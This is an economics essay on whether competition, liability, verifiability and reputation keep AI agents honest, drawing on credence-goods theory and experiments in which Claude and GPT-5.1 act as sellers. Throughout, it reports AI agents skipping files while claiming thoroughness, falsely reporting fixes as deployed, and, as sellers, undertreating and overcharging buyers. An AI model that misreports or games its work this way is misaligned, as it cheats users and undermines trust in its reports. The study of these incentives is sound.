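The buyers in the model expect the shallow job and pay accordingly. Real users may instead believe an agent's claim that it was thorough. If they believe every company's claim equally, the company charging 5 for honest work will seem to offer the same product as the others at a higher price. Users will choose the cheapest, and the price will still fall to 3. Competition keeps their bills low, but half of them end up with an unsolved problem and a false report that it was solved.

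A log of the agent's actions can provide verifiability if the buyer can read it and the company cannot alter it. But under a flat fee, the company would still prefer shallow work, because its margin on that work is still 4 higher. The buyer would see that the job was shallow but not whether a shallow job was enough.

Charging by use can create the opposite problem. If the company marks up its computing cost by half, it charges 3 for the shallow job and 9 for the thorough one. Its margins are 1 and 3, so it earns more by doing the thorough job every time. If it instead adds a fixed fee of 1 to the cost of any job, it charges 3 and 7, the equal-margin prices from before. So when a buyer does not know how much work a task needs, a log leads to honest service only if the company earns the same on both jobs. But a user who wants every file in a folder read already knows how much work the task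 needs, and can refuse to pay if the log shows that the agent skipped some.

The right fee also depends on whether the company has spare computing power. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a seller working at full capacity compares profits per unit of capacity, because a long job takes the place of several short ones. If the thorough job uses three times as much computing power, it must earn three times the margin to be as profitable. The company that marks up its costs by half meets this condition exactly, with margins of 1 and 3. Its price list therefore encourages padding only when some of its chips are idle. Dulleck and Kerschbamer half-seriously advise readers to choose an expert with a long queue.

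Dulleck and Kerschbamer also doubt that customers would accept equal margins. A garage with idle mechanics would have to earn as much on a fuse as on an engine, and most people would think the fuse was a swindle and tell their friends. An AI company might meet the same reaction if it added the same fixed fee to the price of a one-line correction as to the price of a week's work. Uniform hourly rates at garages come close to equal margins without provoking this reaction, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that they may be an example of equal margins in practice.

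### Where agents depart from the model

Buyers can compare margins only if they know the seller's costs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this "obviously a very strong assumption" and adopt it because every model with verifiability needs it. It seems especially strong for AI agents, because a buyer may see the price per task or per unit of text but is unlikely to know what either costs the company to supply. Without knowing those costs, a buyer will find it hard to tell a price list of 3 and 7 from one that rewards shallow work.

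The assumption that buyers are alike also fails, as it does in nearly every market. In theory, this alone does little harm, because competition pushes both prices down to cost for everyone. Differences between buyers matter when sellers have some power over prices, which is plausible for agents because only a few companies make the leading models. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, find that such sellers offer different customers different amounts of advice. When buyers differ mainly in how expensive their problems are likely to be, some get more service than they need. More competition would therefore improve honesty here as well as lower prices.

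Partial knowledge can also make buyers easier to cheat. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hyndman and Ozerturk in which some customers have imprecise information about how serious their problem is. Among the customers who value a repair most, sellers are most likely to cheat those whose information suggests a large problem, because these customers are more willing to believe an expensive diagnosis. For example, a shop owner who already suspects that her slow website needs a rewrite would be easier to persuade to buy an unnecessary one.

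The assumption that buyers are committed partly fits AI agents. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider it reasonable when repair is more or less a by-product of diagnosis, as with a broken part inside a gearbox. An agent often finds and fixes a bug in the same run, so the user has no chance to take its recommendation to another agent first. But the user can give the whole task to another agent afterwards, and may lose little by doing so.

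A seller who offers liability at a single price can lose buyers with small problems when second opinions are cheap. If a rival offers to do small jobs for 4 and prices large ones so high that nobody accepts, buyers try the rival first. The sellers charging 5 are left with the large problems, which cost 6 each to solve. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, with these costs, this can happen whenever a second examination costs the buyer less than 2. Sellers then specialise and still provide the right service, but every buyer with a large problem pays for two examinations. A company that guaranteed any bug fix at one price could similarly lose the easy bugs to cheaper agents. Verifiable service avoids this problem because sellers can keep the price of each service close to its cost.

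If fixed prices prevent sellers from specialising in this way, some fraud can survive. Sellers sometimes overcharge customers who have small problems, and customers sometimes reject an expensive recommendation and go elsewhere. The risk of rejection is just large enough to keep sellers from cheating all the time. This is close to what Darby and Karni described. Easy switching can limit fraud without eliminating it.

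An agent has to spend computing power to find out whether a quick search is enough, and it can get the answer wrong. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses the same numbers and states the standard assumption that sellers learn each buyer's problem at no cost and with 100 percent accuracy. Suppose the diagnosis instead costs 0.5. At the equal-margin prices of 3 and 7, a company that pays for the diagnosis earns 0.5, and one that guesses earns 1. So although equal margins remove the reason to give a dishonest answer, they also leave companies with no reason to spend money finding the right one.

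Liability does better here. At a price of 5, a company that pays for the diagnosis still earns 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average. A company that skips it has to do the thorough job every time to be safe, and loses 1. Competition can also make diagnosis less worthwhile. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) studies experts whose effort nobody can observe and who compete with discounters that cannot diagnose problems. Customers can take the expert's advice and buy from the discounter. A user could similarly pay an expensive agent to find a bug and a cheap one to fix it.

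The last assumption is that sellers are honest when they gain nothing by cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer say a slight feeling of guilt would be enough to keep a human mechanic honest in that case. An AI agent does the work, but the company collects the margin. Even if equal margins give the company no reason to prefer one job over another, the agent may still stop early because of habits it acquired in training. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often skipped files, even though a company that charges by the amount of text earns less when they do. This suggests that fees alone don't determine how thorough an agent is.

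An agent may also not know that it failed. Every false bill in the model is deliberate, because the seller knows what the buyer needed and what it provided. But the agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" may have missed that the old version was still running. No price list can make an agent report a failure it hasn't noticed. The company can pay for more checks, but under a flat fee without liability it bears the cost of checks that buyers cannot see. A log may not reveal the mistake, since it can show that the agent ran the right commands without showing that they worked. Liability gives the company a reason to pay for checks, because the company then bears the cost of a failure whatever the agent believed, but only if somebody discovers the failure.

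## When the threat of losing customers makes honest reporting pay

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's basic model, a buyer deals with a seller only once, so a cheating seller has no later sales to lose. Companies that sell AI agents hope to serve the same buyers for months or years. If a buyer discovers a false completion report and leaves, the company loses the profit it would have made on that buyer's later tasks. Economists have worked out how large this profit must be to keep a seller honest, but they disagree about whether competition leaves sellers with enough of it.

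### Why honesty needs a profit margin

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied a market in which buyers' only protection is the threat to leave. No court enforces promises, and managers care only about money. Buyers can judge the product's quality only after buying it, but they share what they learn freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

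Even this threat fails under perfect competition. Competition pushes the price of a high-quality product down to the cost of making it, so an honest firm expects no profit from future sales and loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers expect firms to cheat, so they pay only for the lowest quality. Klein and Leffler conclude that a firm will keep its promises only if the price is far enough above cost that its future profits exceed the gain from cheating once. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

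Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the margin must be. Take the agent whose thorough job costs 6 in computing power and whose shallow job costs 2, and give it a task that always needs the thorough job, such as reading every file in a folder. At a price of *p*, a company that does the work properly earns *p* − 6 on every task. A company that skips files earns *p* − 2 once and then loses the buyer. If *r* is the interest rate over the time between two purchases, thorough work pays when

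(*p* − 6) × (1 + *r*)/*r* ≥ *p* − 2, or *p* ≥ 6 + *r* × (6 − 2).

With *r* at 0.05, the price must be at least 6.2. The extra 0.2 is the premium that keeps the company honest.

This calculation assumes that the buyer always notices a shallow job. If the buyer notices only some of the time, the company can expect to cheat repeatedly before it loses the buyer, and Shapiro's formula then divides the premium by the detection probability:

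| Chance that the buyer notices a shallow job | Lowest price that keeps the company thorough |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.20 |
| 50% | 6.40 |
| 10% | 8.00 |
| 5% | 10.00 |

If the finished task is worth 10 to the buyer and the chance of detecting skipped work is 5 percent, the price needed to keep the company thorough is also 10, so the buyer gains nothing. If the chance is lower, the required price is more than the buyer would pay. A buyer who checks one random file out of 80 has a 5 percent chance of catching an agent that skipped four.

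Delay also raises the premium, roughly in proportion to the number of purchases a buyer makes before learning the quality of a job. Frequent purchases lower it, which gives agents an advantage over garages. For a buyer who assigns a task every working day, an annual interest rate of 5 percent gives an *r* of about 0.0002. Even if that buyer notices only 1 percent of shallow jobs, a premium of 0.08 is enough.

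However, the company may also lose buyers for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as a rival's more capable model. If 5 percent of buyers leave this way between tasks, the company discounts future sales about as heavily as it would at an interest rate of 5 percent per task. The premium then returns to roughly the levels in the table.

Competition does not necessarily remove the margin. Klein and Leffler distinguish costs that a firm can recover by leaving the market from costs it cannot. An AI company that leaves can stop renting chips but cannot recover what it spent on training its model. It may therefore charge well above the computing cost of each task and still make no profit overall. Losing a buyer then costs it money, which gives it a reason to do good work. A company that resells another company's model has less reason, because it has spent little that it could not recover.

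### A condition for admitting failure

The sellers in these two papers decide whether to do good work. A company whose agent has already failed at a task must instead decide whether the agent should admit the failure or hide it. The calculation below illustrates that decision with invented numbers and does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose the company charges only for tasks that its agent reports as finished. If the agent makes a false report, the company collects a fee *f*. The buyer finds out with probability *q*, and a buyer who finds out leaves with probability *b*. If the agent admits the failure, the company collects nothing, and the disappointed buyer leaves with probability *a*. Let *W* be the profit the company expects from later tasks if the buyer stays. The two reports are then worth:

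- False report: *f* + (1 − *qb*) × *W*
- Honest report: (1 − *a*) × *W*

Honesty pays when the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means

*q* ≥ (*a* + *f*/*W*) / *b*.

Suppose that 20 percent of buyers leave after an honest failure and 80 percent leave after discovering a false report, that the fee is 1, and that a buyer who stays is worth 10. Honesty then pays if the detection probability is at least (0.2 + 0.1)/0.8 = 0.375. If competition cuts the value of keeping the buyer to 4, the threshold rises to (0.2 + 0.25)/0.8 = 0.5625. A buyer who samples ten of 80 files has a 42 percent chance of catching an agent that skipped four, so honesty pays when keeping the buyer is worth 10 but not when it is worth 4.

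However valuable a buyer's future business is, the threshold stays at or above *a*/*b*, which is 0.25 in this example. The threshold equals 0.25 if the company charges for computing power whether or not the task succeeds, because a false report brings in no extra fee. If a false report does earn a fee, and buyers are as likely to leave after an honest failure as after a lie, no detection probability makes honesty more profitable than lying.

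Warnings between buyers can lower the threshold considerably. If the company also loses one other buyer of the same value with each discovery, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.375 to 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17. A penalty for false reports would lower it too.

The difference between *a* and *b* may be small. Luu kept using Codex after exposing its fake video, so a buyer does not always leave after discovering a false report. A buyer could well leave after an honest report of failure if they believe another agent would have finished the task, though field studies are needed to measure how often customers leave honest sellers. *b* also depends on rivals, since a buyer who thinks all agents misreport has little reason to leave the one that got caught.

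Easier switching raises both *a* and *b*. It can also lower *W*, because companies have to cut prices to keep their buyers and the buyers stay for less time. Here are three invented versions of the same market, each with a fee of 1:

| Switching | *a* | *b* | *W* | Detection probability at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Easier | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.375 |
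| Very easy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.72 |

Most buyers stay even after catching a lie when switching is hard. If switching is very easy, many leave after an honest failure, and those who stay bring in little profit. Other numbers would give a different pattern, but in general, easier switching lowers the threshold only if *b* rises by a larger proportion than *a* + *f*/*W*. Easier switching might also raise the detection probability, because a buyer who can easily give the same task to two agents can compare their reports.

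### Whether easy switching makes sellers work harder

A firm without competitors may have trouble staying diligent. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) explains why, drawing on an argument by the economist Bengt Holmström. After a firm has had a long run of successes, customers become convinced that it is a good one and blame any later failure on bad luck. The firm can then slack off without losing them. Customers who foresee this will not expect it to keep working hard.

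Competition can solve this problem in Hörner's model. Customers pay in advance and cannot see how hard a firm works, but they can see whether the result is good. Some firms are always lazy, and even diligent firms sometimes fail. A customer whose firm has just failed can switch freely to a rival that has never failed. To keep its customers, a firm therefore needs them to think it is at least as good as its rivals. In the equilibria Hörner focuses on, customers leave after a single bad result, so firms have a strong reason to keep working hard.

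This is harsh on diligent firms. In one of Hörner's numerical examples, diligent firms succeed 70 percent of the time and lazy ones 35 percent, and only 5 percent of new firms are diligent. By Bayes' rule, ten successes in a row raise the probability that a firm is diligent from 5 to 98 percent, but only 2.8 percent of diligent firms achieve this.

The result depends on customers being able to see bad outcomes and leave at no cost. Hörner notes that the argument in the basic model fails if switching is costly, because customers who are almost certain that their firm is good will not pay to leave it over one failure. In Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), high-quality firms end up with more customers even though buyers judge quality imperfectly after using the product, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

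Unlike Hörner's firms, an agent can sometimes hide a bad result. If buyers leave after every failure they learn of, *a* and *b* both equal 1, and the threshold for honesty becomes 1 + *f*/*W*, which no detection probability can reach. Such buyers give a company the strongest reason to finish its work, but also the strongest reason to conceal a failure. More forgiving buyers would make it safer for the company to admit failure. Hörner discusses equilibria in which customers stay with a firm that failed if it lowers its price, but the firm then has less reason to work hard.

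Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, reaches a much less favourable result for competition. In this model, customers learn about every firm's quality after each period, and once a firm has cheated, they refuse to pay it more than the price of low-quality goods. Shapiro's formula gives the price that keeps firms honest, with a larger premium if a firm's number of customers varies from period to period. But firms can gain by undercutting this price.

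Suppose four companies each serve 25 buyers at the honest price of 6.2, making 0.2 on each. One of them cuts its price to 6.1 for one period and attracts five more buyers, who stay after the price goes back up. It earns 30 × 0.1 = 3 in that period instead of 25 × 0.2 = 5, a loss of 2. In every later period it earns an extra 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is worth 20 today at an interest rate of 5 percent, so the price cut is clearly profitable.

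The new buyers are right to trust the cheaper offer, because skipping work would save the company 4 per buyer at either price, and it still expects to earn the full margin on these buyers later. But its rivals can make the same calculation, so the price of 6.2 does not last, and at a permanently lower price companies would rather cheat. Kranton proves that under these conditions there is no equilibrium in which all firms always deliver high quality.

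The result holds only if a price cut wins enough customers who stay. If they leave as soon as the discount ends, the firm gives up some of its margin and gains nothing lasting. The cut must also not make the firm's number of customers more erratic, because a firm with unusually many customers is tempted to cheat them all and quit. Finally, firms must be unable to punish a rival for cutting its price.

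Hörner and Kranton differ mainly over what buyers infer from a low price. Hörner's buyers take a price cut as a sign that the firm will stop trying, so firms don't cut prices. Hörner defends this suspicion by arguing that prices are already as low as they can be without removing the reason to work hard, but concedes that sophisticated buyers might read the cut differently. Kranton's buyers accept the low price because they reason that a firm's honesty depends on the prices it expects to charge in future. An AI company that discounts its agents to win long-term users could therefore have good reason to do careful work during the discount. It could lose that reason later if rivals' discounts keep its margin from recovering.

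Kranton's evidence is thin. It includes Rose's study of American airlines, which found that more profitable carriers had better safety records, especially among small carriers. Kranton also points to medieval guilds, which combined quality rules with limits on competition. German butchers' guilds banned worm-eaten meat in sausages, and many guilds stopped members from working after nightfall and restricted the number of apprentices. The limits on competition also protected members' profits, so the history does not prove that guilds adopted them to maintain quality. In Kranton's model, though, customers' refusal to buy from cheats is not enough to sustain quality unless something also protects sellers' profit margins.

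### When buyers misread what they see

Sellers in these models improve their reputation by doing better work, but they can also improve it by doing the wrong work if the right work looks suspicious. Wolitzky (2024) calls this "pandering" in the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*.

The standard example, from Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), is a car mechanic. A good mechanic wants to give each car the repair it needs, either a new engine or a cheap tune-up. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Drivers see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one mechanic in ten is bad and half of all cars need a new engine. After a mechanic replaces three engines in a row, the chance that he is bad rises from 10 percent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125), or 47 percent, even if all three cars needed new engines.

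If a good mechanic worries that replacing one more engine might scare customers away for good, he will give the fourth car a tune-up even if it needs an engine. Drivers who foresee this have no reason to hire even a good mechanic, and the market can collapse. In Ely and Välimäki's model, the mechanic's wish to look good in the current period destroys everything drivers and mechanics could have gained from trading.

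*When is Reputation Bad?* identifies the assumptions behind this result. Buyers must be free to stay away, and anything the seller could do to make them want to hire it must carry some risk of looking like what a bad seller would do. The result also assumes that buyers are short-term customers. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when everyone has long-term aims. A driver who expects to use the same garage for years gains from learning whether the mechanic is good, and may risk a few visits to find out.

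Limiting what customers remember does not help much. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, studied the same mechanic when drivers see only recent repairs. With a long memory, the market still fails, because drivers who stay away leave no new evidence for later drivers, who then stay away too. With a short memory, the mechanic has no reason to do the wrong repair, but drivers also learn too little for his record to affect their choice.

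An agent that reports honestly can face the mechanic's problem. A careful agent would warn that a hard task will take far more work than the buyer expected, but so would an agent whose company wanted to pad the bill. A report that the agent could not finish can come from an honest agent facing an impossible task or an incompetent one facing an easy task. If buyers cannot tell which, a company that cares about its reputation may prefer agents that sound confident and finish quickly. Agents have an advantage over the mechanic, because many of their buyers are regular customers and can try them on tasks whose difficulty they already know.

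Buyers can also give sellers too much credit. Spiegler (2006), in *The market for quacks*, considers healers whose treatments don't change a patient's chance of recovery. If patients reasoned correctly, nobody would buy treatment. But they rely on anecdotes, and a healer whose last patient recovered looks effective. Price competition therefore does not drive useless healers out of business.

Adding healers does not reliably help patients. If half of all patients recover anyway, someone who hears one story about a single useless healer has a 50 percent chance of hearing about a recovery, but the chance of hearing about at least one rises to 97 percent with one story about each of five such healers. More competitors can push prices down, but they also produce more success stories. In Spiegler's model, the harm to patients does not simply rise or fall with the number of healers. Szech studied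 patients who rely on word of mouth about specialists of differing quality, and found an equilibrium in which welfare falls towards zero as the number of specialists grows.

Spiegler's result assumes that buyers mistake a good outcome for evidence of good work. *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) describes the more general case, in which people value worthless actions because they draw false causal conclusions from data. Buyers can make the same mistake about security reviews by agents. Most small companies will not suffer a serious break-in next month, whether their agent read every file or only half of them. If each owner recommends the agent because nothing went wrong, even an agent that skips most of its work can collect good reviews. In the honesty condition, *q* is then close to zero, and word of mouth spreads praise instead of warnings.

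### Models of competition between AI providers

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* applies the repeat-purchase argument to AI. Competing agents buy answers from the makers of generative models and resell them to users. An agent can spend effort checking an answer first, but users cannot see whether it did. If an answer turns out to contain a hallucination (a false statement made up by the model), the user stops buying from the agent, and the agent loses future income. The threat of this loss makes agents check their answers, and the paper's economic model has a single equilibrium in which reputation works this way.

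Users in this model differ in how much they value accuracy. As the share of demanding users grows, agents check more and charge more, so the model predicts more careful checking in law and medicine than elsewhere. The higher price fits Klein and Leffler's argument that honesty needs a profit margin. However, the result assumes that a hallucination ends the relationship, which can happen only if the user discovers it. A lawyer is more likely to discover that a case was invented than that a search missed the most important one, so the threat of losing the lawyer's business gives an agent less reason to search thoroughly than to avoid inventing cases.

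*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) assumes that users can tell which providers' predictions are correct for them. Each user picks at random among those providers. Providers compete for the largest share of users, and they sometimes do best by choosing a less accurate model.

Suppose there are 100 users. Model A is correct for 80 of them, model B for 70, and both for 55. If two providers both use A, each gets 40 users and the other 20 get no service. If one switches to B, it gets the 15 users whom only B serves correctly and half of the 55 whom both serve correctly, or 42.5 on average. The provider that kept A also gains, rising to 52.5. The number of users with at least one accurate provider rises from 80 to 95. In Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments, a few providers were usually enough to bring this number to its maximum, often after each had updated its model once.

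Competition serves users well here because an inaccurate provider cannot win their business. That assumption roughly holds for a bug fix that the buyer can test before paying, but not for a research memo, where the buyer could still choose an agent that falsely claimed a full search.

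## Experimental markets with human sellers and with AI sellers

Economists have tested many of these predictions by paying people to play buyers and sellers. The experimenter knows what each buyer needed and what the seller did, so can record cheating that the buyer never noticed. The experimenter can also add or remove competition without changing anything else. In newer experiments, language models play the sellers, and sometimes the buyers too.

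### Human sellers with and without competition

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment on credence goods, with 936 students. They used the game of small and large problems described earlier, with the same costs and values. Any buyer or seller who did not trade in a round received 1.6. The students played in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds and earned 14 euros on average.

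The game had sixteen versions, one for every combination of liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. With competition, buyers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose one. Without it, the computer paired each buyer with a seller at random. With reputation, each seller had a fixed number, so buyers could remember how that seller had treated them, but they never learned how the seller had treated anyone else.

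The table covers the twelve versions with at most one safeguard. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with a large problem who got the small service. Overcharging is the share of buyers who needed and got the small service but paid for the large one. Efficiency is 0 if people gained nothing by trading and 100 if every buyer got the right service.

| Safeguard | Competition | Reputation | Buyers who traded (%) | Price paid | Undertreatment (%) | Overcharging (%) | Efficiency (%) |
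|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 45 | 7.08 | 53 | 88 | 18 |
| None | No | Yes | 63 | 7.14 | 56 | 62 | 27 |
| None | Yes | No | 73 | 5.35 | 73 | 79 | 13 |
| None | Yes | Yes | 85 | 5.80 | 64 | 62 | 14 |
| Verifiability | No | No | 50 | 6.44 | 60 | – | 16 |
| Verifiability | No | Yes | 60 | 6.60 | 38 | – | 30 |
| Verifiability | Yes | No | 88 | 5.19 | 53 | – | 34 |
| Verifiability | Yes | Yes | 93 | 5.58 | 36 | – | 46 |
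| Liability | No | No | 82 | 7.77 | – | 75 | 84 |
| Liability | No | Yes | 76 | 7.56 | – | 70 | 72 |
| Liability | Yes | No | 99 | 5.42 | – | 70 | 92 |
| Liability | Yes | Yes | 98 | 5.24 | – | 66 | 96 |

Without safeguards, competition lowered prices and brought in many more buyers, but it did not make the market more efficient. Undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 percent. The increase was not statistically significant, but sellers were no more honest than without competition.

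Buyers did get somewhat better value with competition. Based on these figures, a visit to a seller solved the problem about 74 percent of the time without competition and 64 percent with it. But the price fell by more than the quality did, so the value of a visit after subtracting the price rose from about 0.3 without competition to 1.0 with it. Buyers would still have earned more by staying out and collecting 1.6.

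Theory predicted that competing sellers without safeguards would charge 3 and always provide the small service, but real sellers charged more and cheated less. Even without safeguards, competition or reputation, 27 percent of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds, though they could have earned more by cheating. About as many provided the small service and charged the higher price every time.

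Sellers who set higher prices for the large service were less likely to undertreat, and this link was stronger under competition. That fits the argument that sellers need a profit margin to be honest. However, sellers chose their own prices, so low prices may not have caused the undertreatment.

Buyers were less likely to trade again after they noticed cheating. In the versions without liability, competition or reputation, 57 percent of buyers who had received a sufficient service traded again in the next round, compared with 32 percent of those who had been undertreated. But these buyers could not tell sellers apart, so they could punish a dishonest seller only by avoiding all sellers.

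Without a safeguard or competition, letting buyers recognise sellers increased trade and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but undertreatment stayed about the same. Sellers earned more, but buyers did not. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers may have become too trusting.

### Seeing the service and guaranteeing the result

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability, but it did not improve efficiency on its own. One reason is that sellers rarely posted equal margins. Without competition or reputation, only about 4 percent of their price lists had them. The most common list charged 6 for the small service and 8 for the large one. At these prices, the seller makes 4 on the small service and only 2 on the large one, so undertreating is more profitable. The prices still look fair, because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 3 on average.

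Sellers who posted equal margins were not always honest either. They gave 40 percent of buyers with small problems a large service they didn't need. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to sellers' dislike of earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 for the small service and 8 for the large one, the seller makes 2 either way. A buyer with a small problem earns 6 from the small service but only 2 from the large one, so an envious seller prefers to provide the large one.

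When buyers could see which service they got, competition raised efficiency from 16 to 34 percent, mainly because more buyers traded. With reputation as well, efficiency reached 46 percent. Undertreatment, the share of buyers with large problems who got the small service, fell from 60 percent but was still 36 percent. This is the experiment's best evidence that competition can support honesty. These buyers could see what the seller did, remember who did it and go elsewhere, much like a user who can read an agent's log.

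Liability had a much larger effect, raising efficiency to 84 percent without competition and 92 percent with it. Adding verifiability brought no further gain. Competition also moved most of the money to the buyers, whose average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56. Sellers' earnings fell to 1.23, less than they would have received for not selling.

Yet 70 percent of the buyers who needed and got the small service in this market paid for the large one. The sellers solved every problem, as the rules required, and then misreported how they had done it. Overcharging did little harm here because the two prices were usually close. An agent's false report of how it did a job may do more harm, for instance if the buyer skips a security check because the agent claims to have run it.

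### When buyers notice every bad job

Competition worked much better in an experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2007), which Dulleck and colleagues compare with their own. The experiment used a market for an experience good, so buyers always noticed low quality after buying. Reputation made this market more efficient, and competition helped even more, because sellers provided high quality to attract buyers in later rounds. The results were the same whether buyers knew only their own history with a seller or the seller's full record.

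If every problem in the credence-goods game were large, the versions without safeguards would be the same as the experience-goods game, because the small service would always fail and the buyer would always notice. In the actual game, half the problems are small, so a seller who never provides the large service still satisfies half of its customers. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this is why reputation had so little effect in their experiment.

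This comparison is the closest laboratory evidence on detection probability, though it draws on separate experiments rather than one that varied only detection. It suggests that competition can lose much of its effect even when half of a cheating seller's customers find out. An agent that skips a few files in a long review may be caught much less often than that.

Price competition may also weaken reputation. In *Price Competition and Reputation in Credence Goods Markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) let sellers build a reputation and compared markets where sellers set prices with markets where prices were fixed. They found more fraud under price competition, because falling prices discouraged sellers from competing on quality. Giving buyers more information about sellers' past conduct did not necessarily reduce fraud.

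### Human buyers and AI sellers

Erlei ran a one-round version of the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When Claude played all eight roles, the market usually failed. In 320 markets without liability, no buyer approached a seller. Prices were mostly too high, and buyers expected to be cheated. With liability, every buyer approached a seller.

People did better trading with each other than with Claude. In online experiments with participants in the United States, 66 percent of buyers approached a human seller when there was no safeguard, and 15 to 20 percent of human sellers overcharged. When Claude was the seller, 44 to 50 percent of buyers approached it. Claude had instructions to maximise the earnings of the person it represented, and it always did the small job and charged for the large one.

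Markets with human sellers produced 61 percent of the highest possible income, compared with about 38 percent for markets with AI sellers. Yet sellers earned more by using Claude. Four human sellers together earned an average of 3.2, while four AI sellers earned between 5.2 and 10, depending on the examples Claude had seen. Sellers gained more from cheating than they lost from having fewer buyers, so a seller who cared only about money would have preferred the AI.

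In one version with verifiability, Erlei gave Claude a record of 300 earlier choices by human buyers. Claude then charged 4 for the small service and 8 for the large one, which gave it the same margin on both. Buyers approached Claude about as often as human sellers (67 and 66 percent). Claude then gave every buyer the small service, although this earned it nothing extra. It had learned to set prices that attract buyers, but it did not act as honestly as buyers expected from a seller with those prices.

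### Telling buyers what the AI is trying to do

In another experiment, human sellers could run their own business or leave it to Claude. Most chose Claude, and more did so when they could choose its objective. The two most popular objectives were *selfish*, which maximised the seller's earnings, and *cooperative*, which maximised the combined earnings of seller and buyer. About 20 percent of those who used Claude made fairness its only objective.

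Some buyers could see which objective each seller had chosen, while others saw only the prices and whether the seller used an AI. Without safeguards, disclosure had these effects:

| | Objectives hidden | Objectives disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who approached any seller | 66% | 80% |
| Customers who chose a selfish AI | 53% | 11% |
| Customers who chose a cooperative AI | 20% | 58% |
| Share of the highest possible income | 52% | 74% |

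When objectives were hidden, buyers could see only the prices, and selfish AIs won the most customers because they were cheaper. They charged 3 and 5, while cooperative AIs charged 4 and 8. But a selfish AI did the small job and charged 5, which solved the problem only half the time and left the buyer with nothing on average. An honest seller charging 4 and 8 would have left the buyer with 4 on average.

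This is the strongest experimental support for both hypotheses about competition. When buyers knew which sellers were cooperative, they switched to those sellers, leaving the selfish ones with few customers. When buyers did not know, competition favoured sellers that cheated, and the efficiency gain disappeared. Efficiency was 52 percent in markets with hidden objectives, about the same as the 51 percent in markets where every AI seller was selfish.

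Sellers as a group had little reason to want disclosure. They earned 1.5 each on average when they could choose their AI's objective and buyers could see it, compared with 1.9 when every AI was selfish and buyers did not know. A single seller with a cooperative AI would gain by revealing the AI's objective, but only if buyers believed it.

Buyers had good reason to believe the disclosures in this experiment, because they came from the experimenter and described Claude's actual instructions. A company can advertise an honest agent without giving buyers any way to check the claim, and may not know itself whether the claim is true. Claude mostly followed a one-sentence objective in a simple game, but the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested misreported long file reviews without anyone asking them to.

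### GPT-5.1 over sixteen rounds

Claude's buyers and sellers met only once, so sellers had no future business to protect. Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, play all eight parts for 16 rounds. The sellers in each market all had the same objective (selfish, cooperative or fair) or none at all. Erlei and Meub ran each version 15 times. The table compares the markets that had competition but no safeguard with the human markets from 2011.

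| Sellers | Reputation | Buyers who traded (%) | Price paid | Undertreatment (%) | Overcharging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | No | 73 | 5.35 | 73 | 79 |
| Humans | Yes | 85 | 5.80 | 64 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | No | 77 | 4.66 | 100 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | Yes | 88 | 4.63 | 87 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish | No | 67 | 3.95 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish | Yes | 78 | 4.11 | 100 | 95 |
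| GPT-5.1, fair | No | 100 | 4.37 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1, fair | Yes | 99 | 5.32 | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1, cooperative | No | 100 | 3.43 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1, cooperative | Yes | 100 | 3.42 | 3 | 7 |

Selfish sellers and those with no stated objective began with high prices and cut them over the first few rounds. Buyers then entered the market and kept buying, although nearly all of those with large problems got the small service. They responded to how low the prices were, not to which service the prices encouraged sellers to provide. They also mostly chose the same seller. When sellers had no stated objective, a seller with any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 in the human markets.

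Buyers failed to use what they learned about individual sellers. In the selfish markets with reputation, the four buyers together earned an average of 55 over the 16 rounds, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out.

The effects of reputation were small and mixed. Among sellers with no objective, undertreatment fell from almost 100 percent to 87 percent, while overcharging rose from 62 to 100 percent. The actual overcharging rate probably rose because buyers ended up with different sellers. Each seller decided how it would treat all four buyers, including those who went elsewhere, and across these decisions reputation made sellers slightly less inclined to overcharge.

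Reputation also seemed to increase total income in the markets with no objective and reduce it in the selfish ones, from 15.2 to 9.8 per round. But the market can produce only about 12 per round if half of all problems are large and sellers never solve them. Buyers in the market that produced 15.2 must therefore have had more small problems than large ones, which could explain much of the drop.

Verifiability did not prevent undertreatment in these markets either. Selfish sellers and those with no objective undertreated at least 97 percent of the buyers with large problems, whether or not buyers could recognise the sellers. In the human markets with verifiability and competition, the undertreatment rate was 53 percent without reputation and 36 percent with it.

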